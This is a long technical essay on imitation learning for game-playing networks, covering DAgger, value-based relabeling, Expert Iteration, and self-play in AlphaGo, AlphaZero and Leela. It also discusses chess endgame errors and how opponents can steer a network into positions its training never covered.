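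Normally β₁ is 1, so the expert plays the whole first round and the first trained network is an ordinary clone. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually. If it halves each round, the expert still chooses 6% of the moves in round 5, and 92% of 40-move games contain at least one expert move. By round 10, about 8% do. The expert helps early on because a poor network often reaches positions that later networks never will. But the average of β over all rounds has to approach zero, or the data will keep including games that the network couldn't have played alone.

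### One round in chess

In chess, the expert would be Stockfish. If a network trained on ChessBench played 10,000 games and made 40 moves in each, there would be 400,000 positions to label. The labeling method that Ruoss and colleagues used takes about 1.5 seconds per position, because Stockfish spends 50 milliseconds on each of roughly 30 legal moves. Labeling all the positions would take 600,000 seconds, or about seven days, on one processor and less than three hours on 64.

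Giving the engine more time to produce better labels probably isn't worthwhile. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move, the network they trained on the results solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% at the usual setting.

A bigger problem is that the new positions would be a tiny share of the training data. ChessBench has about 530 million positions and took 8,864 processor-days to label. After one round of DAgger, only one training position in 1,300 would come from the network's own games, and after 20 rounds the share would still be 1.5%. The training program would have to sample each new position far more often than each old one, or start from a much smaller dataset.

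Most of the new positions would also be fairly ordinary. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a network blunders on 1% of moves until its first blunder and on 5% afterwards, about 69,000 of the 400,000 positions come after a first blunder. Positions from the same game also resemble each other. For this reason, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which applied DAgger's procedure with a tree search as the expert, took only one position from each game.

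### The guarantee

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the networks satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

- J is the expected total cost of a game. In chess, this can be the expected number of points lost.
- π̂ is the network that DAgger returns, and π* is the expert.
- u is recoverability, the most that one wrong move can cost if the expert plays on from there.
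- T is the number of moves the network makes in a game.
- ε_N is the error rate of the best single network of the chosen kind, averaged over the positions from all N rounds.
- O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T.

"Enough rounds" means a number roughly proportional to uT.

The proof treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a network and is scored on that network's error rate in the positions the network itself reaches. A learning method has "no regret" if its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single network chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. The N networks' average error on their own positions then approaches ε_N, the best single network's average error, and at least one of the N networks must do as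 well as their average. That network rarely errs in positions it reaches itself, which cloning doesn't guarantee. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to chess networks, though it can still guide how they are trained.

The guarantee is also weaker in chess than it looks. If one careless move can turn a won game into a lost one, u is a full point. With T = 40 and ε_N = 1%, the bound on the loss is then 0.4 points plus the constant. When only the result counts, plain cloning already has a bound of Tε, so DAgger's bound grows just as fast with the length of the game. Even a modest constant could exceed the single point at stake, though running more rounds than the theorem requires shrinks it.

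But u is a worst-case value, so the bound treats every error as if it were the most damaging one possible, while many of a network's errors may do little harm. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much relabeling helps in practice.

### Karts, Mario and Atari games

The clearest success came in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart at fixed speed around a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The program used a linear formula to turn a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. A human supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images, and every method ran for 20 rounds.

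The cloned program kept falling off the track, and more laps by the human didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. Both methods were compared at equal amounts of training data, so the difference came from which images the human labeled.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions, and used four linear classifiers, one for each button. Each round added 5,000 labeled moments. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so its games had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but it was then trained on the expert's moves for those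 moments and learned to jump free. It traveled about 3,000 units on average through randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long.

The Mario results also show the effect of β. When the expert gave no help after the first round, Mario's average distance was 2,980. When β halved each round, it was 3,030, perhaps because the expert sometimes freed Mario, so the data contained fewer copies of the same stuck moment. When β shrank by only 10% each round, the expert was still choosing 14% of the actions in round 20, and learning was much slower.

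These games suit DAgger unusually well because the expert can repair most mistakes. The game puts the kart back in the middle of the track after a fall, and a stuck Mario can still jump. In chess, an engine can't recover a lost bishop. The learners were also far simpler than a modern network.

In 2014, Guo, Singh and colleagues ran a test closer to chess in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*. Their expert was a tree search that tried out thousands of futures in the game's emulator and took seconds to choose an action. They trained a deep network to copy its choices from the last four screen images. For the fixed data set, the search played 800 games. For the interleaved version, the search played 200 games and the network trained on them. The network then played the next 200 while the search labeled each state, and they repeated this until they had 800 games. This is DAgger with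 β = 0 after the first round, except that the network also made a random move 5% of the time. The two data sets have the same number of games but not exactly the same number of labels, since games vary in length.

| Game | Fixed data | Interleaved data | The search itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 21 |
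| Q*bert | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

Relabeling raised the score by 8% to 23% in four games, closing 17% to 43% of the gap between the network and the search, and made no real difference in the other three. One likely reason the rest of the gap remained is that the search used the true state of the game, while the network had only the screen.

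The networks in the table made random moves 5% of the time during testing. When Guo and colleagues removed the random moves, the gain in Q*bert fell from 14% to less than 1%, while the gain in Breakout grew to 41%. The interleaved data may therefore have helped in Q*bert mostly by training the network to cope with random moves.

The best evidence that the choice of positions matters comes from Enduro. Doubling the number of games to 1,600 raised the score from 558 to 581 with fixed data and from 601 to 670 with interleaved data. The network therefore scored higher with 800 interleaved games than with 1,600 games played by the search.

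Relabeling also passes on the expert's limitations. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than the search could look ahead, so neither the search nor the networks that copied it pursued this reward.

### Lost positions and the cost of a move

Many of the labels DAgger collects in chess would provide very little information. A player who is ten pawns behind has a win probability of about 2.5% under the Lichess formula. Losing another pawn lowers it to 1.7%, whereas losing a pawn in an even position lowers it by nine percentage points. Stockfish still returns a best move in the lost position, and the cloning loss gives that move as much weight as one that decides the game.

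Besides wasting labels, this can make a bad policy look good. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car learning to drive along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy, so a policy that drives off immediately can agree with the expert almost perfectly. Something similar is possible in chess, because a player about to be mated often has only one or two legal moves, and a network can easily match Stockfish there. The validation test at the end of DAgger should therefore measure game results rather than agreement with the engine.

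A partial fix is to stop labeling a game once the network is hopelessly behind, but continue when it is far ahead, since these networks are known to be weak at finishing won games. Another is to start with a high β and lower it each round, so that the expert helps the network avoid lost positions while it is still weak. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, took this approach to train language models that fix software. Their larger model solved 29.8% of a standard set of tasks, 3.6 percentage points more than when it was trained with the best rival method.

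The more thorough reply is to label each move with what it costs. Let W(s, a) be the win probability after move a in position s, and a* the best move. The network then trains to minimize

Σ π(a | s) [W(s, a*) − W(s, a)]

which is the win probability it expects to give away. Suppose the best move in a position leads to a 60% chance of winning, another leads to 59% and a third to 20%. One network gives the best move a probability of 0.7 and puts the rest on the 59% move. Another also gives the best move 0.7 but puts the rest on the 20% move. Their cloning loss is identical. Their expected costs are 0.3 and 12 percentage points. In a lost position all the costs are close to zero, so the position nearly drops out of training without anyone having to remove it.

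AggreVaTe is Ross and Bagnell's version of DAgger with such labels. In its general form, the learner plays up to a random moment and tries some action. The expert then finishes the game to show how good the action was, so each game yields one label. An engine can estimate how good every legal move is without playing the game out, and the 1.5 seconds per position in the chess budget already cover this.

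The guarantee also improves, because it no longer includes the worst-case factor u. Up to terms that vanish with more rounds, the extra points lost are at most T times the average points lost per move by the best available network, measured on the positions from all rounds. If a network errs on 1% of moves and an average error loses 0.1 points, the limit over 40 moves is 0.04 points, compared with 0.4 under DAgger's bound when u is a full point. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that a learner trained this way can overtake its expert if some policy it can represent is better than the expert. This seems unlikely when the expert is Stockfish, but quite possible when it is an ordinary human player.

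The evidence that value labels work better than move labels is mixed. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues' value-trained networks were clearly stronger than their network trained to imitate moves, even with equal numbers of labels. In four of seven Atari games, Guo and colleagues' network trained on the search's value for each action did clearly worse than their network trained on the search's choices. It did clearly better only in Q*bert. None of these value-trained networks learned from positions it had reached itself, so neither result tests Ross and Bagnell's proposal to combine such positions with value labels.

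### Moves that need a follow-up

Stockfish evaluates positions on the assumption that strong play follows. AggreVaTe similarly calculates the cost of a move as if the expert took over afterwards. Ross and Bagnell concede that this fails in cases like the tightrope described earlier, where the expert's best route is too hard for the learner. Cost labels still train the learner to take that route, because its cost is low when the expert follows it.

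*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much this matters in chess. It compared two kinds of advice to a player who has to continue the game alone, Stockfish's best move and the move with the highest expected score for a player of that strength. A network trained on 256 million positions from human games estimated the expected scores.

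They first tested the advice in simulation, using 500,000 positions from games by players rated between 800 and 2400. In each position, they made the recommended move and had the human-imitating network play both sides to the end of the game 64 times. The move chosen for the player beat Stockfish's move by more than two percentage points at a rating of 800, but by only about 0.3 points at 2400.

They then recruited 20 players for 600 games. Each game started just after the recommended move, from positions where the simulations predicted a gap of at least 20 points. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for their level, and the gap at the lowest level was over 35 points. The strongest players showed no difference. These positions were deliberately extreme, so the gaps are not evidence about typical moves.

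This study covers advice to humans rather than DAgger, but it suggests that the problem is real for weak players and small for strong ones. It may be smaller still for a network that trains on Stockfish's moves throughout. When Narayanan and colleagues allowed advice on many moves in the same game, Stockfish's moves became the better choice because the player also had help with the moves that followed. For players rated 2400, this happened once advice covered more than about 5% of moves. A network that learns most of Stockfish's moves resembles a player who gets frequent advice.

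Part of the advantage of the human-level advice may also have come from traps rather than follow-ups. The simulated opponent was as weak as the player, so a move could score well by setting a trap that such an opponent would miss. That benefit would disappear against a strong program.

Removing the problem entirely would require labels that give the value of each move when the network itself plays the rest of the game. Estimating these values requires playing many complete games from each position, and the values change whenever the network does.

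### Errors from limited capacity

Some errors come from a network's limited size and would remain under any labeling scheme. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on all of ChessBench, using the same labels. None overfitted, and the larger networks had a lower loss even on the positions they trained on. The three solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4% of puzzles, respectively. Errors from limited size keep ε_N in DAgger's guarantee above zero however many rounds the algorithm runs.

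Relabeling can still help a limited network by changing where it makes mistakes. The kart's linear formula surely couldn't reproduce a human's steering in every image, but training it on the right images kept the kart on the track. But a network with little spare capacity may get worse in ordinary positions as it learns unusual ones, so anyone who tries this in chess should test the network on both.

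### Choosing which positions to label

When labeling takes a lot of computation, it makes sense to label only the positions where the network is likely to be wrong. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses little computation to create several versions of a single network by switching off random parts of it, then sends the expert only the states where the versions' answers vary most.

In a simulated car race, DADAgger learned to complete a lap in all five runs when it queried 20% of the states. When the same number of states was chosen at random, only two of five runs succeeded. At 40%, random selection also succeeded in all five runs, probably because consecutive images are so similar that skipping some loses little information.

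Disagreement has a serious weakness as a guide. Haridas and colleagues found in their own tests that the network was sometimes confident and wrong, so the algorithm skipped the state and the network repeated the mistake. If a chess network is confident that it can take a pawn on h3, the algorithm would never query the engine about the move that traps its bishop. Disagreement can also be high when the choice matters little, as in an opening with five good moves.

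Chess has an easier safeguard, because an engine doesn't tire as a human does. A very short Stockfish search before and after each of the network's moves would find most of the large drops in win probability, and a longer analysis could then focus on the positions around them. But labeling every position in a full round takes only seven processor-days, so careful selection matters much less than in robotics.

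### Expert labels in self-play chess

The closest chess experiment is in Rajamäe's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations* (2026). Rajamäe trained three small programs by self-play, using a later version of AlphaZero. Two of them also consulted Stockfish when the outcomes their search found after its chosen move varied more than usual, which happened in about 5% of positions.

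One of the two programs raised the weight of Stockfish's move in its training target to equal that of the search's top move, and drew an eighth of each training batch from these corrected positions. The other trained an extra network to distinguish Stockfish's moves from the program's own, and used it to steer the search toward moves that resembled Stockfish's.

| Training | Stockfish queries | Games won against the self-play program | Lichess rating | Training time |
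|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | – | 1195 | 11.4 hours |
| Corrected targets | 1.21 million | 65.5–70% | 1187 | 19.6 hours |
| Extra network | 1.15 million | 75–78% | 1198 | 21.9 hours |

Both programs clearly beat the one trained by self-play alone. Their results correspond to a lead of roughly 115 to 220 points under the usual Elo formula. The lead disappeared on Lichess, where they played other programs, so they may have mostly learned how to beat a similar program. All three programs trained on 20.5 million self-play positions, but the Stockfish labels took extra computing time. The self-play program might have caught up if it had received the same extra time. Rajamäe concludes that the improvement is small relative to the computation the queries require.

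According to the thesis, this happened because Stockfish's labels improved the network's suggestions of which moves to consider but were not used to improve its estimates of who was winning, which the search mainly relied on in uncertain positions. In the most uncertain 5% of positions, the first choice of the network trained on corrected targets lost 183 centipawns on average, compared with 195 for the self-play network. After search, the move it played lost 210, compared with 202 for the self-play network.

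A move-imitation network has no search to override its move, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. Over all positions, the median loss from the network's own first choice was 11 centipawns with corrected targets and 27 without. This is mildly encouraging for relabeling, but each network was judged on positions from its own games, and one set may have been harder than the other.

The thesis also differs from DAgger in that the program played Stockfish's move whenever it consulted Stockfish. The mistake it was about to make therefore never reached the board, so the training games contained fewer examples of how to play on after a mistake.

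No published study appears to have compared DAgger with cloning in chess at an equal number of labels. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of tests for language models that includes chess, reports a related experiment. One model learned by reinforcement learning, in which it played games and learned from the results. A clone then learned from the games the first model had played during training. The clone was far weaker, even when it learned from only the last ten rounds of games. But its labels were the first model's own moves, including its mistakes, and no engine corrected them.

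The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could start from one cloned network and use Stockfish to label 400,000 positions from new human games and another 400,000 from the network's own games. They could then train a copy of the network on each set, giving the new positions equal weight, and compare how often the two copies blunder in their own games before and after a first mistake. A third copy, trained on human positions with a few random moves added, would show whether the network learns anything from its own mistakes that it doesn't learn from random ones.

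## What self-play's own positions contribute

DAgger needs an expert that already plays better than the network. Self-play programs make their own expert by adding search to the network. AlphaZero trains its network to match the search that chose the moves in its games, and the improved network then guides a stronger search in the next games.

Like DAgger, AlphaZero therefore learns from labels on positions that its own play produced, so self-play may remedy compounding errors. Self-play programs also differ from ordinary move-imitation networks in several other ways, any of which could explain why they play well.

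### Relabeling with an expert that improves

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* makes the link to DAgger explicit. In its algorithm, Expert Iteration, the network is the apprentice and a tree search is the expert. In each round, the apprentice plays games on its own, the search picks moves in positions from those games, and a new apprentice trains on the search's choices. The new apprentice then guides the search in the next round. If the algorithm keeps the data from all rounds but the apprentice doesn't guide the search, it is DAgger.

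The experiments used Hex on a 9-by-9 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates 10,000 games to choose each move and gives more of them to the candidate moves that have done best so far. It labeled 100,000 positions from games between faster versions of itself. Three rounds of ordinary DAgger then added 300,000 positions from the apprentice's games, with the same expert labeling them.

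These rounds raised the network's rating by 120 points, enough to win about two games in three against its earlier self. The network also won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, without searching. In the Atari experiments, networks stayed well below the search they were trained to imitate. But the Hex training set had also become four times as large, and the network was not compared with one trained on 400,000 positions from the search's own games, so the new positions and the extra data could each account for much of the gain in Hex.

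Changing only the labels had a smaller but clearer effect. Two networks trained on the same positions, one learning only the search's final choice and the other learning how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves. They predicted the search's move about equally well, but the second was about 50 rating points stronger. This gives some support to Ruoss and colleagues' suspicion that their cloned chess network would have done better with Stockfish's full distribution over moves.

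Improving the expert made a much bigger difference. The search guided by the trained network beat the plain search in 97% of games, even though running the network halved its speed. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56% of games against its original version. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

As the expert improves, its old labels also go out of date. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this because it compares the network with one fixed expert. Old labels seem to have done little harm in Hex, where a version that kept all its data did marginally better than one that kept only the latest 243,000 moves.

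### What else changes

When self-play replaces imitation of a fixed set of games, four things usually change at once:

- The positions come from the program's own games.
- The labels come from its own search, or from the results of its games.
- The amount of data can grow for as long as the program keeps playing.
- The objective may change from matching a move to winning.

The network's design often changes as well. The table shows what differs in five comparisons. AlphaGo (2016) and AlphaGo Zero (2017) are Google DeepMind's Go programs.

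| Comparison | Positions | Labels | Amount of data | Objective | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex network before and after DAgger | Differ | Same expert | Differs | Same | Same |
| AlphaGo's policy before and after self-play | Differ | Differ | Differs | Differs | Same |
| AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human games | Differ | Differ | Differs | Nearly the same | Same |
| Leela and the ChessBench network | Differ | Differ | Differs | Differs | Differs |
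| Leela-style networks trained on games by different networks | Differ | Similar | Probably similar | Same | Same |

### AlphaGo and its imitation-trained parent

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from a Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on a test set. They then gave a second network the same design and the same weights and let it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted the network's weights in the direction

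z ∇ log π(a | s)

for every move a that it had played, where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without z, this would be the behavioral-cloning update with the network's own moves as labels. With z, the network copies itself when it wins and moves away from what it did when it loses.

Without search, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against its parent, a lead of about 240 rating points. Both networks started with the same weights, so the lead must come from the extra training, but that training changed everything in the table except the design.

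The training opponents all descended from the parent, so the network may also have inflated its lead by learning to exploit the parent's particular weaknesses. That can't explain the whole lead, because the network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The second is that the self-play network picked each move at random according to its probabilities. If its parent did the same, the parent would sometimes have played the weak moves that humans occasionally choose. Self-play concentrates probability on the best move, which makes these weak moves rarer. The parent could have avoided many of them without further training by always playing its most probable move.

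This concentration was a disadvantage inside the full AlphaGo program, where the imitation network was better than the self-play network at suggesting moves for the search to examine. Silver and colleagues think this is because humans choose a more varied range of promising moves.

AlphaGo also used a value network to predict who would win from a given position. When trained on complete human games, the network memorized their results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. This nearly eliminated the gap, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

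The improvement came at least partly from having many separate games. Positions from one game are very similar and all share the same result, so a network can easily memorize that result, whoever played the game. AlphaGo Zero's developers later largely avoided this problem when training on human games by giving much less weight to predicting results.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compared two kinds of training label in Hex, using networks that learned from their own games. AlphaGo's method and Expert Iteration started from the same imitation-trained network, but the first learned from game results and the second from the moves the search chose. Expert Iteration produced stronger networks and trained them faster, as measured by the number of network evaluations.

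A game result is a crude label because it rewards the mistakes in a won game and penalizes the good moves in a lost one, while a search can evaluate each position separately. So a network that trains on its own positions still depends heavily on the quality of its labels.

### AlphaGo Zero and human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, using almost the same loss.

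The network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained program within the first 24 hours of training.

A network can predict moves better and still play worse. The human training games were by amateurs, so a network that copied them perfectly would play like an amateur. AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that soon became much stronger than amateurs. It also had far more data, since 4.9 million games at about 150 moves each contain more than 700 million positions, over 20 times as many as the original AlphaGo's human data set. The result is good evidence that the whole self-play procedure beats imitating amateurs, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the positions rather than from better labels and more data.

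Both programs in this comparison used search, so it doesn't show how well the two networks would have played alone. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it.

The self-play network predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately than the human-trained network, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from the paper's table. A sentence in the manuscript states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) This less famous result is more informative about unfamiliar positions, because positions from human games should be less familiar to a network that has never seen one, yet it judged them better. The comparison is a little unfair, because predicting results had only a hundredth of the usual weight in the human-trained network's training. Still, it suggests that what a network learns from self-play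 can carry over to positions that other players reach.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much a network's design affects playing strength. They trained four designs on the same two million stored self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one added over 600 rating points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Comparisons between networks of different designs have to allow for effects of this size.

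### Leela and the ChessBench network

Ruoss and colleagues ran a chess tournament between networks trained by self-play and networks trained on human positions labeled by Stockfish. None of the players in the table searched more than one move ahead.

| Network | Source of positions | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | Human games | Scores every legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
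| Leela, policy | Self-play | One pass on the current board | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | Self-play | Scores every legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, policy | Self-play | One pass on the current board | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | Self-play | Scores every legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |

The ratings of the ChessBench network and Leela's policy network differ by seven points, and each has a margin of error of about 15 points. So a network that never trained on its own games was as strong as one trained on self-play games, and it solved more puzzles. This at least shows that strong play without search doesn't require self-play.

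The ChessBench network scores every legal move instead of imitating moves, so it is fairer to compare it with Leela's value network, which also scores every legal move, than with Leela's policy network. The ChessBench network takes about 57 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 4 for the policy network. Leela's value network is about 120 rating points stronger than the ChessBench network and solves about the same share of puzzles. Leela also receives the move history, which helps it avoid repetitions.

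That match also helps explain the puzzle results. Lichess puzzles often begin after a human blunder, and such positions are probably rarer in games between strong programs. The lower score of Leela's policy network probably has more to do with having to choose a move in one pass than with any shortage of such positions in its training data, since the value network from the same system solves 95.9% of the puzzles.

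Leela's policy network is over 500 points stronger than AlphaZero's, although both programs learned from self-play and Leela began as a copy of AlphaZero's method. Ruoss and colleagues warn that some conclusions hold only for comparisons among their own networks, where they could keep everything else fixed.

Monroe and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer networks. They kept the large ChessBench network's rating at 2299 and tested two Leela networks of about 190 million parameters. The margin of error was around 40 points.

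| Leela network | Rating, policy | Rating, value | Puzzles, policy | Puzzles, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional design | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Chessformer design | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

In this test, the ChessBench network solved 94.2% of the puzzles. One Leela network was much weaker than the ChessBench network and the other was stronger, even though both learned from Leela's self-play. The Chessformer policy network also used far less computation, at 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move compared with 427 billion for the ChessBench network. Because design makes this much difference, neither tournament shows whether self-play positions are better to learn from than human ones.

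### Learning from another network's games

Monroe and colleagues trained the Chessformer network on stored games rather than its own. A smaller network had played those games in an April 2024 run, searching 600 positions per move. Chessformer still became stronger than that network.

In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues varied which kind of network played the training games. Chessformer networks trained on games by convolutional networks became almost as strong as those trained on games by other Chessformers. They conclude that the strength of the search matters far more than which network guides it.

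This comes closest to testing whether a network benefits from positions its own kind of play produces. A convolutional network should make somewhat different mistakes from a Chessformer, so its games should lead to somewhat different positions. If it mattered a lot that training positions closely match the network's own play, the convolutional games should have been worse training material.

But the evidence is weak. Monroe and colleagues mention the result in one sentence and give no ratings. Search had corrected many of the networks' mistakes in both sets of games, so the positions may have differed very little. The researchers also measured overall strength, which could hide a weakness in positions that follow a blunder.

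### Mistakes in solved endgames

Chess endgames with few pieces show what self-play can miss, because databases called tablebases hold the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to test Leela in nine endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. The test covered every position in which a move could throw away a win or a draw, about 20.7 million. A move counted as a mistake only if it worsened the result, so a slow win counted as correct.

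The table shows the results for a strong network in the six endgames with four pieces.

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2.43 million | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2.06 million | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1.58 million | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against queen | 4.32 million | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5.51 million | 13,227 | 196 |
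| Pawn against pawn | 4.73 million | 20,884 | 423 |

Across all nine endgames, the network alone went wrong in 0.23% of positions, compared with 10% for a network from the start of the same training run. Self-play had therefore taught Leela these endgames very well, but not perfectly, even though they are among the simplest positions in chess.

The remaining error rate was higher in rarer kinds of position. Queen against rook is usually a win for the queen, and 3.4% of the positions tested were draws. The network went wrong in 2.0% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate under best play, groups with fewer positions also had higher error rates.

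One explanation is that the network makes more mistakes in situations it has rarely trained on. But the size of each group measures training exposure only indirectly, because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase and left counting those in Leela's training games to future work. Some rare groups may simply be harder, since a win that takes many moves often leaves little room for error. The tablebase also includes many positions that sensible players would never reach, so 0.23% isn't the chance of a mistake in a real endgame.

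In these tests, searching with 400 simulations per move cut the total number of mistakes by 98.5%, from 47,586 to 714. If search is anywhere near as effective during AlphaZero-style training, it leaves a different gap there. It prevents most of the mistakes the network would make alone, so the network gets little practice in playing on after them. Expert Iteration doesn't have this gap, because its apprentice plays the training games without search.

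Search can also supply a wrong label. In one position from Haque and colleagues' tests, the network slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but the search chose a king move that only draws until it had run more than 2,000 simulations. A training run with 1,600 simulations per move, the number AlphaGo Zero used, would have trained the network toward the drawing move. In another position, both were wrong, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

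An outside expert such as a tablebase would have given the right label immediately. A self-play program can correct such a mistake only once its evaluations of the later positions improve, and this depends on its games reaching those positions often enough.

### Devices that widen the range of positions

Without added randomness, a self-play program would tend to repeat the same few lines. One way AlphaGo Zero avoids this is by choosing each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probabilities proportional to how many simulations the search gave each move. If weak moves get 1% of the simulations at each turn, about a quarter of games will include at least one weak move in this phase. The search then plays on as well as it can, so these games resemble DART's noisy demonstrations, in which an expert has to recover from an error caused by the noise.

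After move 30, AlphaGo Zero always plays the move with the most simulations, so it plays bad moves mainly when its search is wrong. Its self-play games therefore contain few late positions in which a player has just made a simple mistake.

The second device adds noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search. The search uses

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

where p is the network's probability for a move and η is random noise that favors a few arbitrary moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1% and the noise gives it 10%. The search then starts with a probability of 2.6% for that move, 26 times as high. This is often enough for it to discover a strong move that the network had overlooked. If the move turns out to be bad, the search soon drops it. So the noise does more to improve the labels than to bring bad positions onto the board. AlphaZero uses the same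 device and, as Silver and colleagues explain, adjusts the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

These devices seem to cover ordinary openings well. AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself and played each of them frequently during training. But positions can also drop out of a program's training data. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per iteration and trained only on the latest 500,000, so a line it stopped playing would disappear from the data after 20 iterations. In tests, its overall strength rose smoothly with no sign of serious forgetting, but its opponents were mostly other versions of itself, which might have stopped playing the same lines.

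Resignation also removes late positions from the self-play data. AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games to save time, but it played 10% of its games to the end as a check that it wasn't giving up too many winnable ones. Those games also supplied some positions from the final stage.

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, deliberately leaves the main line of its games. It sometimes forks a game by going back to an earlier position, trying a different move and playing on. It also searches some side positions, which are one move away from the game it played, and trains on the results. Like a position labeled right after a random move, a side position mainly teaches the network how to reply to an unusual move. A forked game also shows how the player who made that move should continue.

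Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, start training games from an archive of stored positions instead of always using the normal starting position. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, their program learned more from the same amount of training than standard AlphaZero did. They attribute this mainly to more varied positions and to shorter games, which give the program more independent results to learn from. Here too, the method changes the amount of useful data as well as the positions.

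All of these techniques produce positions close to those the program reaches in its own games. None of them searches specifically for positions where the program fails, and opponents who do search for such positions have beaten very strong Go programs.

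## Opponents who steer the game into unfamiliar positions

In a two-player game, the opponent can deliberately lead the network away from the expert's positions, whereas in single-agent imitation only chance and the learner's own mistakes do this. A network can therefore copy an expert perfectly in every training position and still lose to an opponent who avoids those positions.

### A perfect copy that loses

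In a small made-up game, the opponent opens with either a solid move or a gambit, and the network then replies once.

| Opponent's move | Network's reply | Result for the network | Seen in games between perfect players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Correct | Draw | Always |
| Solid | Any other | Loss | Never |
| Gambit | A | Win | Never |
| Gambit | B or C | Loss | Never |

A perfect opponent never plays the gambit, because a perfect player would answer with A and win. Every game between perfect players therefore consists of a solid move and the correct reply, and ends in a draw. A network trained on a million such games learns that reply and makes no errors on new games from the same source.

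The games contain no information about how to answer the gambit. The network loses two games in three if it picks a reply at random, and every game if it always plays B. The gambit is therefore an excellent move against this network, even though it is a bad one against a perfect player.

Exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain by choosing the best reply to a fixed policy. With perfect play on both sides, the network would score half a point. If it always answers the gambit with B, its worst-case score is zero, so its exploitability is half a point. The single-agent bounds don't rule this out, because they compare how the network and the expert perform against the same opponent.

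Real games have many gambits, and the opponent needs only one that works. If a network has a 95% chance of responding correctly to each of 50 gambits, independently, it has only an 8% chance of responding correctly to all 50. An opponent who can try them all will probably find one that wins.

### Matching the expert's score and resisting deviations

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, separate two goals that are easy to confuse. Their learner advises a group of players, as a navigation app advises drivers. Let J(σ) be a player's average payoff when everyone follows the advice σ. The value gap is the payoff that players lose by following the learner instead of the expert:

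value gap = J(expert) − J(learner)

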